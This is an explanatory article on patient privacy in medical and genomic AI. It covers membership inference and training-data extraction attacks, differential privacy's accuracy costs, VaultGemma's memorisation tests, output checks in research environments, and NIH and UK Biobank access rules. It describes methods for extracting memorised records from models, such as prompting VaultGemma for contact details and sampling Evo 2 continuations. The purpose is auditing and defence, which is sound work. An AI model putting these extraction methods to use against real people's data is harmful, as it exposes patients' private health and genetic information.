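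These scores are for an attacker who has the patient's actual scan and can train models on data from the same source. Few strangers have the scan or such data. But the attack still worked on some patients in the emergency data when it used only their age, sex, main complaints and vital signs, most of which a colleague or relative might know.

Knolle and colleagues also attacked two published chest X-ray models without training any models themselves, using a third published model for comparison. The attacks had AUCs of 0.61 and 0.65. The patients outside each model's training data came from a different hospital than the patients in it, so the attacks may have worked partly by distinguishing the two hospitals' X-rays. Knolle and colleagues point out that a real attacker would often benefit from such a difference too.

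*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* reports more reassuring results for a model that generates medical histories as sequences of codes. When the researchers gave the model only a patient's basic details, it predicted a stigmatised infection little better than chance. With the first 50 codes of the patient's history, its AUC rose to 0.74. The improvement could reflect ordinary medical inference, since a low count of certain immune cells, for example, makes HIV more likely.

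To tell inference from memorisation, the researchers changed a patient's age and ran the model again. If a small change makes the diagnosis disappear, the model has probably memorised that patient. In the two cases they illustrate, hepatitis C and alcohol abuse, the model made the same prediction for people of similar ages, which suggests it had learned a general pattern.

They also ran a membership inference attack on 10,000 records and found no significant difference between patients in the training data and patients outside it. But they used no comparison models, and similar attacks had failed on language models before Hayes and colleagues succeeded with a stronger attack, so this result is only weak evidence that the model is safe.

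### Genomes and UK Biobank's warning

A person can't replace a leaked genome as they would a password, and the genome also reveals information about their relatives. Nemecek and colleagues tested how readily genomic language models, which learn patterns in DNA much as other language models do in text, memorise their training data. They trained four models on sets of 1,000 short sequences, some artificial and others from sources such as bacteria and yeast. They planted 100 random 64-letter sequences in each set, some once and others 5, 10 or 20 times. They then gave each model the beginning of a planted sequence and tried to recover the rest.

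Evo, the largest model, has 7 billion weights. Researchers recovered from it every sequence planted in the three datasets of real DNA, including those that appeared only once. From a small, simple model, they recovered about a tenth of the sequences planted once and nearly all of those planted 20 times.

Extraction recovered only about 12 to 15% of the planted sequences from a third model, DNABERT-2, however many copies there were. The model still showed a clear sign of memorisation, because it predicted the planted sequences much better than new ones. A hospital that had tested only for extraction might have thought the model fairly safe. Membership inference had an AUC between 0.70 and 0.79 on all four models.

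Memorisation was easy because the planted sequences and their copies added 900 items to a training set of 1,000. Nemecek and colleagues kept the dataset small to imitate a laboratory that further trains a large public model on data from a small group of patients.

In *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models*, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked a 7-billion-weight version of Evo 2 as its developers had released it. Its training data contain 8.8 trillion letters of public DNA. They gave the model 300 or 500 letters from a bacteriophage (a virus that infects bacteria) or a plasmid (a small, separate piece of DNA, usually in bacteria) and generated up to 30 continuations of 5,000 letters each. They took eight or more nearly identical continuations as a sign that the model might be repeating its training data.

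From about 2.7 million planned continuations, they got 888 such groups. Of these, 85 matched a training sequence almost exactly over at least 500 letters, and the longest match covered all 5,000. But related viruses share long stretches of DNA, so a match doesn't prove memorisation. Stricter checks left 22 matches. Excluding those that closely resembled sequences the attacker already had left 11 or 4, depending on how strict the exclusion was. The last 4 came from two stretches of DNA. So extraction from Evo 2 was possible but rare.

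None of this DNA came from patients, and it is hard to say what the results mean for people. Human genomes are nearly identical, so a model could reproduce a long stretch of human DNA without revealing whose it was. But Nemecek and colleagues note that a few hundred genetic variants are enough to identify most people, so a harmful leak could be much shorter than 5,000 letters.

UK Biobank's *Oversight Committee Report* (2026), written after sellers offered participants' data online in April, warns of "a reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt an AI model trained on participants' records to reproduce those records. It cites no experiment. The evidence for this risk is strongest for large generative models trained on a small dataset or on repeated records, and much weaker for models trained in a single pass over a very large dataset.

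### Testing a model before it leaves

Staff at a trusted research environment can't train a hundred comparison models for every file a researcher wants to take out. *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models* (Preen and Smith, 2025) suggests starting with tests that need less computation and attacking only the models that pass them. It covers single decision trees and two methods that combine many trees, random forests and XGBoost, all of which work well on tables of patient data.

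The easiest test is to check a model's settings before training it. These include how many times a decision tree may split the patients and how small its final groups may be. Preen and Smith tried thousands of combinations of settings on six datasets, most of them medical, and ran the likelihood ratio attack on the resulting models. The same settings tended to be risky regardless of the dataset. For single trees, the riskiest were mostly those that allowed eight or more levels of splitting and final groups of seven patients or fewer.

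Researchers turned the results from one dataset into simple rules and used them to predict the riskiest fifth of settings in the other five datasets. The rules were right 89 to 97% of the time, but calling every setting safe would have been right 80% of the time. The rules caught between 78% and 98% of the risky settings.

Avoiding those settings usually reduced accuracy only slightly. For random forests on one dataset, the best achievable AUC for the medical prediction fell by 0.005, while the attack's AUC fell by 0.13. A hospital can reasonably ask researchers who want to use a risky setting to show that they need it.

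After training, staff can run quick checks on the model's structure. Preen and Smith adapted these from the rules that checkers already use for tables and regressions:

- The model should have been trained on at least ten more records than it has adjustable numbers.
- Any group of patients to whom it gives the same answer should be larger than a minimum size.
- It shouldn't be completely certain about anyone, since that resembles a table in which all 60 people in a group test positive.

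Nearly all the models that failed these checks were vulnerable to the attack, so a failure is a good reason to refuse release. But many models that passed were vulnerable too, so staff should also attack the models that pass.

The attack's results are hard to interpret when a dataset is small. With 1,000 people outside the training data, a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 means a single mistake, so luck largely determines how many contributors the attack finds. Preen and Smith tested about 73,600 combinations of settings, methods and datasets. At the two low false positive rates they checked for significance, only 451 and 97 of the results were significantly better than chance. They suggest comparing the records the attack rates as most likely to have been in the training data with those it rates as least likely, which usually gave a clearer result.

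Preen and Smith are adding their rules and checks to sacro-ml, a free software package that also runs current attacks. The package came from SACRO, a British project to automate part of output checking, and lets staff follow GRAIMATTER's advice to simulate attacks before release. The new rules and checks don't yet cover neural networks, where staff most need help.

### What a failed attack proves

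None of these tests can show that a model is safe, because someone may later find a better attack, as happened with language models. Differential privacy limits how well any possible attack can work, but the limit is often far above what any known attack achieves.

With Gaussian noise, no attack can have an AUC above Φ(μ/√2), which is about 0.58 at ε = 1 and 0.88 at ε = 8 when δ = 0.00001. The attack by Hayes and colleagues had an AUC below 0.70 on language models trained without added noise. A sceptic could conclude that the guarantee at ε = 8 is weaker than the protection normal training already provides.

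But the 0.70 is an average over many texts, while the 0.88 is a limit for every contributor. Anna's score of 0.97 would exceed that limit, as would the scores of a tenth of the people in the skin dataset under the largest model. Differential privacy most helps people with high scores, which an average can hide.

Knolle and colleagues checked this by training models on heart tracings and mammograms at several values of ε. Patients' scores fell as ε fell, and in most cases they stayed within the guarantee. At ε = 1, however, some patients' scores exceeded the limit because the guarantee covered one record at a time, and the mammogram dataset averages more than 18 images per woman. Knolle and colleagues conclude that full protection requires a guarantee for each patient.

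Some of the gap between the leakage that attacks find and the leakage that the guarantee allows comes from the proof's worst-case assumptions. The usual accounting for DP-SGD assumes an attacker who sees every intermediate version of the model, while most attackers see only the final one. The rest of the gap may exist because researchers haven't yet found the strongest attacks. Nobody knows how large each part is, so a hospital can't assume that the true risk is close to what today's attacks find.

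Supporters of differential privacy conclude that only a proof can protect the most unusual patients, because tests may miss the risk to them. Supporters of controlled access conclude that staff should screen models, run test attacks on those that pass, and keep the risky ones inside the secure environment. Preen and Smith add that differential privacy is poor at preventing class disclosure, because its guarantee weakens as a group gets larger. The US National Institutes of Health has been more cautious than either side, pausing the sharing of generative models trained on its restricted genomic data.

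Knolle and colleagues recommend "verifiable risk mitigation strategies and/or strict access controls" for vulnerable models, so their evidence of leakage doesn't by itself favour differential privacy over controlled access. A failed attack is more useful evidence if the hospital keeps the model on its own machines, because it can withdraw the model when someone publishes a stronger attack. Once the weights are public, the model has to withstand every later attack.

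## What differential privacy costs in accuracy

If the hospital trains its heart-failure model with differential privacy, the added noise makes the model less accurate for the other hospitals that use it. The loss of accuracy depends mostly on how many patients contributed. With millions of contributors the loss can be small, but with a few thousand the model may be useless.

### Why the number of contributors matters

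In each step of DP-SGD, the hospital adds noise with standard deviation σC to the sum of the clipped gradients, then divides by the batch size L. The noise on each number in the average gradient therefore has standard deviation σC/L, which shrinks as L grows. With σ = 4 and batches of 200 patients, as in the earlier example, it is 0.02C.

Each weight gets its own noise, so in a network with a million weights, noise of 0.02C per weight adds up to a random push about 20C long (0.02C × √1,000,000), while the average gradient can't be longer than C. Training can still work because the noise points in a new direction at every step and partly cancels out, while the patients' gradients keep pointing roughly the same way.

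The hospital can't solve this with larger batches alone. If it puts all 20,000 patients in every batch, L grows a hundredfold. But an attacker then knows that every step used every patient's record, so σ has to rise to about 400 to keep the same guarantee, and 400C/20,000 is 0.02C again. Once batches are reasonably large, the noise on each number is roughly

C√T / (μN)

where T is the number of steps, N is the number of contributors and μ is the strength of the guarantee (about 0.25 here, or an ε of about 1). The batch size no longer appears. To reduce the noise, the hospital needs more contributors, fewer steps or a weaker guarantee.

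Now suppose a national health service has 20 million records. It can use batches of 200,000 with the same σ and get about the same ε, but the noise on each number is only 0.00002C. In the same network, the total random push is 0.02C instead of 20C. With so many contributors, the service should also choose a smaller δ, which requires a little more noise. But each step has to process a thousand times as many records.

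*Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites a rule that the benefit of larger batches starts to diminish at roughly N√(ε/T) records. For 10,000 steps at ε = 1, that is 200 records for the hospital and 200,000 for the health service.

### Scaling laws for private language models

Developers use scaling laws to predict how well a language model will perform from its size and the amount of computation used to train it. McKenna and colleagues derived scaling laws for training with noise. They trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million weights to fill in missing words, both without noise and at 18 noise levels. They fitted a function that predicts a model's error from its size, the number of training steps and the ratio of noise to batch size.

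Researchers found that the best private model for a given amount of computation is usually at least ten times smaller than the best ordinary one, probably because each additional weight adds noise. With 10²² arithmetic operations, the best private model would have about 100 million weights instead of about 10 billion. Developers would do better to use the computation they save for larger batches.

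More computation also eventually stops helping. With 100 million contributors and ε = 1, the predicted error hardly improved beyond about 10²⁰ operations. To reduce it further, a developer also needs data from more people or a larger ε. McKenna and colleagues estimate that the best way to train a model with a billion weights could require data from a billion people, an ε of about 10 and 10²³ operations.

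These laws assume that each person contributes one piece of text. They also come from fairly small models, so their predictions for much larger models would be less certain.

### VaultGemma

Google used this research to train VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights, and released it in September 2025. Google's technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), describes it as the largest language model with public weights trained from the start with differential privacy. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (November 2026) still used it as the example of a privately pretrained model, and no larger one seems to have appeared since.

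VaultGemma's guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Its training data contain 13 trillion tokens, or roughly 13 billion such sequences. Google trained it for 100,000 steps with an average batch of about 518,000 sequences and σ = 0.614, so the noise on each number in the average gradient was about a millionth of the clipping limit. Across a billion weights, the combined noise was only about 4% as long as the longest possible average gradient. With the hospital's noise of 0.02C on each number, it would have been more than 600 times as long as that gradient.

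The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of the same size trained without noise, and with the largest version of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion weights. Google's download page for VaultGemma, *vaultgemma 1b*, lists the tests.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy school science (ARC-e) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Hard school science (ARC-c) | 26.5% | 38.3% | 39.8% |
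| Choosing how a passage continues (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Everyday physical reasoning (PIQA) | 68.0% | 77.4% | 70.5% |
| Social situations (SocialIQA) | 46.2% | 49.3% | not reported |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 62.0% | 68.8% | 61.8% |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

In *VaultGemma*, Google's announcement of the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. The gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 is larger than some of the percentages suggest, because guessing would score about 25% on the hard science questions and 50% on the yes-or-no questions. But noise explains only part of the gap, because Gemma 3 also has a newer design and different training data.

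The largest loss is in trivia, which depends on remembering particular facts. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) studied this by having models write encyclopedia articles and checking each claim against the real article. On science topics, the real articles supported 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. Gemma 2 2B, which is twice VaultGemma's size but had the same mix of training data, scored 50.3%. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, even though the real articles didn't exist when OpenAI trained it.

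VaultGemma wrote false statements instead of leaving out the facts it had failed to learn. In related experiments, Ramesh and colleagues found that noise makes a model spread its predictions over more possible next words, including wrong ones. A doctor could notice a missing fact in a summary more easily than a false one.

### What VaultGemma remembers

Google tested VaultGemma on about a million passages from its training data. It gave the model the first 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether the model produced the next 50. Google found no exact or near copies, while every earlier Gemma model trained without noise had produced some.

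Diwan, Wang and Alabi object in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* that Google mostly tested text that appears only once, which language models rarely memorise. They tried about 15,000 passages that occur at least five times in a public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B. With five attempts per passage, VaultGemma's figure rose to 9.8%.

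Both results are consistent with the guarantee, which covers one sequence at a time. Text that appears in five sequences has a weaker guarantee of 5ε, or 10. Sinha and McKenna say that VaultGemma can generally provide information that appears in many sequences, which matters for a person whose address is on dozens of web pages. They recommend protecting all of a user's data together when the developer knows which data belong to which user.

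Diwan and colleagues also gave VaultGemma 200 simple prompts asking for people's contact details, and two of the answers matched real people. They don't count this as evidence of memorisation because they couldn't check whether those details were in the training data.

### Adding noise only when fine-tuning

Few organisations have billions of sequences of their own. A hospital that wants a model to summarise doctors' notes would usually download one already trained on public text, then fine-tune it, which means training it further on the hospital's own notes. The hospital would add noise only during fine-tuning.

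Fine-tuning a pretrained model makes the task much easier, because the model has already been trained on English and general medicine. The hospital can also freeze the original weights and train a small number of new ones, which greatly reduces the total noise. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for AI services, reports that this kind of fine-tuning, done with large batches, comes close to ordinary training on several language tasks. *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* (Sinha, 2026) shows companies how to do it with the software library that Google used for VaultGemma.

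The choice of public data also affects accuracy. In *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026), researchers used part of the privacy budget to work out which kinds of public text would best prepare a model for people's emails. They then fine-tuned the model on the emails, with a total ε of 1. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts real text, was about 13% lower than with an equal mix of all the public sources.

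But a model can predict text well and still get facts wrong. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a public model with 6 billion weights, on 20,355 Wikipedia articles, including 355 on AI or science that were too new for the model to have already seen. The table shows the share of its claims that were correct when it wrote about the topics of those 355 articles.

| | AI topics | Science topics |
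|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Fine-tuned without noise | 37.7% | 56.1% |

Ordinary fine-tuning improved the model by four or five percentage points, but adding noise removed most of that gain. On AI topics, fine-tuning with noise at ε = 8 brought no gain. Yet on the science topics, the privately trained models often had lower perplexity than the ordinary fine-tuned model, so a developer who measured only perplexity would have missed the problem.

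In a separate experiment, Ramesh and colleagues taught the much smaller GPT-2 invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. Without noise, the model learned a fact that appeared once in each of 15 passes through the data. At ε = 30, the fact had to appear 60 times in each pass, and at ε = 13 even 60 times wasn't enough. The published counts imply a training set of only about 580 sentences, a very hard case for differential privacy. A hospital with 20,000 notes would do better, but it shouldn't expect a privately fine-tuned model to learn a treatment that only a few notes mention.

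The larger objection to this approach is that "public" data also come from people. Cyffers's complaint about guarantees that leave out pretraining applies here, and Google's researchers share it. *VaultGemma* warns that private fine-tuning alone can give "a false sense of security", because a model may already have memorised personal details before fine-tuning. McKenna and colleagues add that developers often collected internet data without people's explicit consent.

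The hospital could instead fine-tune VaultGemma, which is one of the uses Google suggests. Pretraining and fine-tuning would then both have a privacy guarantee, but the hospital would start from a much weaker model.

### Medical images

In 2024 Ziller, Mueller and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy on three image collections of very different sizes in *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging*. The sizes are from their 2023 preprint, *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging*. A perfect score is 100 in every row of the table. In the first two rows, 0 is no better than chance. The last two rows show how well the area a model marked overlapped with the real liver or tumour.

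| Task | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | ε = 20 or 32 | ε = 10⁹ or 10¹² | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, 1.3 million radiology images | 65.0 | 68.8 | 70.0 | 70.8 | 71.8 |
| Skin lesions, 10,000 photographs | 15.6 | 37.5 | 42.8 | 52.0 | 51.7 |
| Finding the liver, 131 CT scans | 42.8 | 74.7 | 79.1 | 91.2 | 91.6 |
| Finding liver tumours, the same scans | 1.0 | 3.0 | 5.6 | 29.7 | 28.4 |

(The radiology models used the larger value in the two columns that give a choice.)

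When trained on 1.3 million images, the model kept about 90% of its score at ε = 1, but with 10,000 it was barely better than chance. The model that marked tumours at ε = 8 was too inaccurate to have any medical use. According to the preprint, most of the medical AI systems then approved in the United States had been trained on fewer than 1,000 examples.

Ziller and colleagues chose ε values of a billion and a trillion to test the threat of an attacker who tries to rebuild patients' images. Values this large guarantee nothing against membership inference. The attacker could interfere with the training settings and see the gradients but had none of the images. Without noise, the attack recovered every image. With the tiny amount of noise that these values require, it recovered none, and accuracy barely changed. Ziller and colleagues conclude that training on sensitive data without any differential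 privacy is negligent.

The result is useful but doesn't prove that the images are safe. One of the strongest known attacks recovered none of them, but at these epsilons, theory doesn't rule out that the strongest possible attacker could recover them all. However, the test was harder than what a hospital would face from most outsiders, because someone who downloads a finished model can't see the gradients or change the training settings.

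Ziller and colleagues also argue that membership inference has "very low practical relevance", because an attacker who already has a patient's scan has little reason to attack the model. A later audit by Knolle and colleagues found near-perfect attacks on some patients, which makes that argument hard to accept in general. Knolle and colleagues give the example of a model that uses routine blood tests to predict how well cancer immunotherapy will work. Anyone who finds out that a person's blood test was in the training data learns that the person has cancer. Georgios Kaissis and Daniel Rueckert worked on both studies, so the disagreement isn't simply between rival groups.

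A hospital that can't accept the accuracy lost with a small ε should still add a little noise, because this barely reduces accuracy and seems to stop at least one serious attack. But it shouldn't tell patients that an ε of a billion keeps their participation secret.

### Other medical data

*Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies published up to March 2025. It concludes that models can remain accurate enough for clinical use at an ε of about 10, especially with images, but often lose a lot of accuracy at an ε of about 1. Some of the results it collected are below. AUC, given here as a percentage, measures how well a model separates one group of patients from another, and guessing would score 50%.

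| Data | No noise | ε of about 8 to 10 | ε of about 1 or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (AUC) | 90% | 87% | 84% |
| Brain scans (accuracy) | 90% | 90% | 82% |
| Recorded speech (accuracy) | 99% | 95% | 88% |
| Health records (AUC) | 80% | 68% | 66% |

Studies can only be compared roughly because they differ in dataset size and in what they count as one unit of privacy. One study of tissue images even reports higher accuracy at ε = 2.9 than at ε = 10, so small differences may be due to chance.

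Health records are a hard case for differential privacy because hospital datasets often have only a few thousand rows but many columns. Ito and colleagues, who had a similar problem with school data, gave four researchers artificial records produced with differential privacy. On average, only 36% of what the researchers found in the artificial records was also true of the real ones.

A newer method reduces the accuracy loss on small tables. In *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model*, Alrawajfeh, Diaconu and colleagues (2026) trained a model called PrivTab on millions of simulated tables, with noise already built in. PrivTab condenses the rows of a real table into a short, noisy summary and makes all its predictions from that, without further training. The hospital can use the summary as often as it likes without using up any more of its privacy budget.

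On 33 datasets, PrivTab generally predicted better than two standard private methods when the privacy guarantee was moderate or strong, including at an ε of around 1. Its advantage over a private neural network was largest on the smaller datasets and mostly disappeared under weak guarantees. PrivTab also avoids the objection about public data, since nobody's records went into the simulated tables. It only does classification, so it could predict whether a patient will develop heart failure but couldn't summarise her notes.

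### Small groups lose the most

Average accuracy can hide large losses for some patients. For example, only 12 of the 20,000 patients have a rare inherited form of heart failure. In a random batch of 200, one of them appears about once every eight steps and can move the total gradient by at most C, while the noise has a standard deviation of 4C in every direction. If half of all patients share a common pattern, together they can move the total by up to 100C. A private model can therefore learn the common pattern but may never learn the rare one.

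Clipping makes this worse because it shortens long gradients. Patients whom the model predicts badly tend to have them, because there is more to correct.

In 2019, Eugene Bagdasaryan, Omid Poursaeed and Vitaly Shmatikov found that DP-SGD reduced accuracy much more for groups with few training examples. A model that classified people's gender from photographs was already less accurate for Black faces than for white ones, and training it with DP-SGD widened the gap.

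Ziller and colleagues' results on liver scans show a similar effect within single images. At ε = 8, the model kept about 82% of its score for the liver but only about 11% for tumours, which take up a tiny part of each scan. The model has the same difficulty learning from this small share of its data as it does with small groups of people.

There is too little evidence on how differential privacy affects accuracy for different groups of patients. Mohammadi and colleagues list only five studies that compared subgroups, mostly by age and sex. Several found that noise can widen the gaps between groups. Only one of the five looked at race, and comparisons by age and sex can't show what happens to people with rare diseases.

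Knolle and colleagues found that patients from underrepresented groups were often the easiest to identify in models trained without noise. Those patients have the most to gain from a privacy guarantee, but the private model is also likely to work worst for them. A hospital should therefore test its private model separately on each group it expects to treat, and collect more data from the small groups if it can.

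### When patients are harmed

In 2014 Matthew Fredrikson and colleagues studied how a loss of accuracy would affect patients, using models that suggest a starting dose of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Too little warfarin can lead to a stroke and too much to dangerous bleeding. The right dose depends partly on a patient's genes. They first showed that someone who knew a patient's dose and a few basic facts could use such a model to guess the patient's genetic variants. They then trained models with differential privacy and simulated clinical trials. When ε was small enough to stop the attack, the simulated patients had a higher risk of strokes, bleeding and death.

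The study is still the clearest warning against judging privacy without considering its effect on medical care, but it is weaker evidence about private training today. It used data from only a few thousand patients and methods that predate DP-SGD. The attack also relied largely on the real link between genes and dose, which doctors need the model to learn. Differential privacy doesn't promise to hide such links, so only enough noise to spoil the model could stop the attack.

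Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026) have since found, in *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, that training *without* noise can also harm patients. They studied patients who contribute data to a model and later return to a hospital that uses it. For example, if a woman's three normal heart tracings were in the training data and she comes back years later with a heart attack, the model may partly recognise her and give too much weight to her earlier good health.

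To measure this, they trained 200 models per dataset, each on the earlier records of a random half of the patients, and compared the models' predictions on the patients' later records. Including a patient's old records changed some predictions by more than 70 percentage points. When patients returned with a new condition, models trained on their old records were more likely to miss it. Some effects were still detectable over 25 years later. The number of missed diagnoses was modest, and these results also came from simulations.

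Differential privacy reduced the problem, but the privacy unit mattered more than ε. The bias remained even at ε = 1 when the guarantee covered each record, but almost none remained in later records when it covered each patient, even at ε = 1,000. This gives some support to Ziller and colleagues' view that very large epsilons can prevent real harm. But in one dataset at ε = 1,000, tens of thousands of the old records still had a detectable effect on the model, and membership inference attacks rely on such effects.

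The models with noise were also less accurate for patients in general, which could harm them. Knolle and colleagues think they overestimated this loss because they protected each patient by discarding all but the latest record. A better method would keep more of the data. Nobody has yet weighed the correct diagnoses that noise would preserve among returning contributors against those it would lose among everyone else.

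### Computation, tuning and the privacy budget

Even when a private model is accurate enough, it may take a lot of computing power to train. DP-SGD has to compute and clip a separate gradient for every record, and it works best with very large batches. Google used 2,048 specialised chips to train VaultGemma. It also shortened the training sequences to 1,024 tokens to make room for larger batches, so the finished model can't take in a longer text, such as a long medical history, all at once. Knolle and colleagues had to reduce their heart-tracing model from 14 million weights to 1.9 million before they could train it repeatedly with noise.

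Developers also have to choose settings such as the learning rate, which determines how far the weights move in each step. They normally try several values and keep the best. If they compare the results on patients' data, the choice reveals a little about those patients, so it has to count towards ε, and leaving it out makes the reported ε too small.

In Alrawajfeh and colleagues' tests, the two standard private methods used part of their privacy budget to choose learning rates. They took about 400 and 130 GPU hours across all the datasets, while PrivTab took 30 seconds because it has nothing to tune. For decision trees, *MammothDP* (2026) describes a way to tune settings without using extra privacy budget.

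Preparing the data can also use up the privacy budget. Before training, developers usually rescale each column by its average and spread, which they calculate from patients' records. To do this privately, they need to know the range of plausible values in each column, but looking up the highest and lowest values would reveal something about the patients who have them. Alrawajfeh and colleagues had a language model estimate the ranges from public descriptions of the columns. On four of five datasets, predictions made using the estimated ranges were about as good as those made using the true ranges.

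The hospital also has to divide its privacy budget among all the models it trains on the same patients. With Gaussian noise, the total μ grows with the square root of the number of models, so 16 models trained at ε = 1 have a combined ε between 4 and 5. To keep the combined ε at 1, the hospital needs about four times as much noise for each of the 16 as it would for a single model. A hospital that retrains every year, or lets several research teams build their own models, has to decide in advance how much accuracy each model will give up.

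## What controlled access costs researchers

Under controlled access, a hospital's researchers can train sixteen models on the exact records without dividing a privacy budget among them, and the last model will be as accurate as the first. But the data's utility also depends on who can use it, how soon, and what they can do with the result. Accuracy scores don't measure the loss to a researcher who waits a year for permission, or who trains an excellent model and then has to delete it.

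### Models that researchers have to delete

In a March 2025 notice, *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications*, NIH decided to treat generative models trained on its restricted genomic data as derivatives of that data. Approved researchers may still train such models if NIH has approved that use. They may share a model or its weights only with collaborators who are also approved users, and they may not keep it after the project closes. A team that needs more time can apply to renew the project.

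Suppose a university team trains a generative model on restricted genomes and reports that it can recognise variants that cause heart disease. A scientist elsewhere who doubts the result can't download the weights and test them. She has to join the project as an approved collaborator, or apply for the same data and train another model. By training another model she might confirm that the method works, but she couldn't find out what was wrong with the first one. Once the project closes, the original team can't check the first model either.

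The notice makes no exception for models trained with differential privacy. A team that gave up some accuracy for a guarantee of ε = 1 faces the same restriction on publishing its weights as a team that added no noise. In its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), open for comments from 30 May to 16 July, NIH did ask which technologies could reduce memorisation and leaks. It also described the restriction as a temporary pause and said it intended to issue guidance on keeping and sharing models.

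The March notice also includes a reminder to researchers not to enter restricted data into public generative AI tools. A geneticist can ask such a tool to write her analysis code, but she can't show it restricted records that the code handles wrongly.

In December 2025, NIH (2025) published a draft policy that would put more data under controlled access. It lists eleven types of human data, including genomes, protein measurements, personal health data, individual results from clinical trials and images of the face or head. Researchers with NIH funding could share these openly only if participants had explicitly agreed and the researchers' institution judged the risk very low, or if a law or international agreement provided for open sharing. A website that only asks users to register wouldn't count as controlled access. Data that researchers had already shared could stay open.

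The draft would also remove some duplicated rules. For example, NIH's institutes could no longer add their own requirements to the genomic policy. Sharing data might therefore involve less paperwork, but more people would need permission to use the data.

Comments on the draft closed on 18 March 2026. The draft has no rule for generative models, although NIH had promised guidance on them. NIH's page for the March 2025 notice links to the request for comments but not to any later guidance, so the pause seems to remain in force.

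### UK Biobank's closed platform

When researchers all work on one platform, its operator can stop everyone's work within hours, whereas a problem at one university doesn't stop the others if each has its own copy of the data. UK Biobank shut its platform on 23 April 2026, nine days after it learned that participants' records were for sale. It began the shutdown at 10:45, ahead of a minister's statement to Parliament, and terminated every running analysis. It emailed 28,582 researchers at 12:15.

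In that email UK Biobank said it expected the platform to return "in the first part of May", which it later admitted was unrealistic. Researchers wrote in about thesis deadlines, conference papers and funded projects with milestones. Most accepted that the suspension was necessary but wanted to know when it would end. By 7 May only 97 requests for help had concerned the incident, which is few for so many users. But this is a poor measure of the harm, because researchers had little to gain by writing to a helpdesk that couldn't restore their access.

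UK Biobank covered the cost of data storage and of the terminated analyses, and Collins extended every project by six months. The extension would have made up for a closure that lasted until 23 October, but Caixin reported on 13 November that the platform still needed officials' approval to reopen. The extra time also can't help doctoral students whose funding ends on a fixed date.

Some researchers can't regain access even with official approval. In *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?*, UK Biobank explains that a researcher's project and institution must also have completed their training, filed their annual reports and deleted old data. A careful researcher may therefore have to wait because someone in another department never confirmed a deletion.

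The platform seems to have been reopening by late November. An invitation dated 26 November, the University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), refers to the dataset "reopening" and offers users an update on the staged return. It's unclear how many researchers had access by then. Under UK Biobank's plan, the first researchers to return can't yet take their results off the platform.

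Researchers without a current project have waited longer. UK Biobank stopped taking applications for new research and hoped to resume in late 2026. It also stopped adding data to the platform. *When will there be any new data releases?* (2026) gives the first half of 2027 as the date for the next release.

Some of this disruption arose because UK Biobank built the platform in the wrong order. If it had installed an airlock before making nearly everyone work there, it might not have needed to close the platform. The closure also perversely penalized the researchers who had moved to the safer arrangement. They lost their work that morning, while researchers who had downloaded data under the old rules could presumably carry on, because they were allowed to keep using their copies until their projects expired.

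### Foresight: trained on a nation's records, then paused

Foresight is a model that predicts the next events in a patient's medical history. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained an early version on data from 1.5 million patients of one London hospital. They trained the next version on de-identified records of about 57 million people in England, inside NHS England's secure data environment. NIHR Maudsley BRC (2025), a London research centre that worked on the earlier version, says this environment is the only way to get access to data on this scale.

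The larger dataset matters most for rare diseases. If a disease affects 1 person in 100,000, the first version could have learned from about 15 patients and the second from about 570. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* gives rare diseases and minority groups as reasons to use the whole population's data. Differential privacy also works worst for patients in these groups.

Foresight turns each admission, diagnosis, vaccination or other coded event into a token, then learns to predict the next one, much as a language model predicts the next word. To estimate a patient's risk, it can generate many possible futures for them. If 80 of 1,000 futures include heart failure within a year, the estimated risk is 8%.

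Training took little computing power by current standards. The model has 243 million weights and was trained in four days on eight graphics processors, according to *Foresight*, a presentation by one of the researchers (Ellershaw, 2025). Getting those processors to where the records were was harder. Ellershaw describes this as a bottleneck, which the team overcame by setting up the first cluster of several processors in NHS England's environment, with support from Amazon Web Services and Databricks. Until then, a university with a much larger cluster of its own couldn't have used it on these records.

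The data were exact but far from complete. They covered November 2018 to December 2023 and contained no doctors' notes, blood tests or scans. NHS England calls the dataset "broad but shallow". The researchers could use it only for work related to Covid-19. The model and its predictions had to stay in the environment under the same agreement as the records.

The team planned to use Foresight to predict people's risk of about 1,500 diseases, both during 2023 and in the 30 days after a Covid infection. They would compare it with a much simpler statistical method and check the results by age, sex and ethnicity. Nobody outside the project has seen how well Foresight performed.

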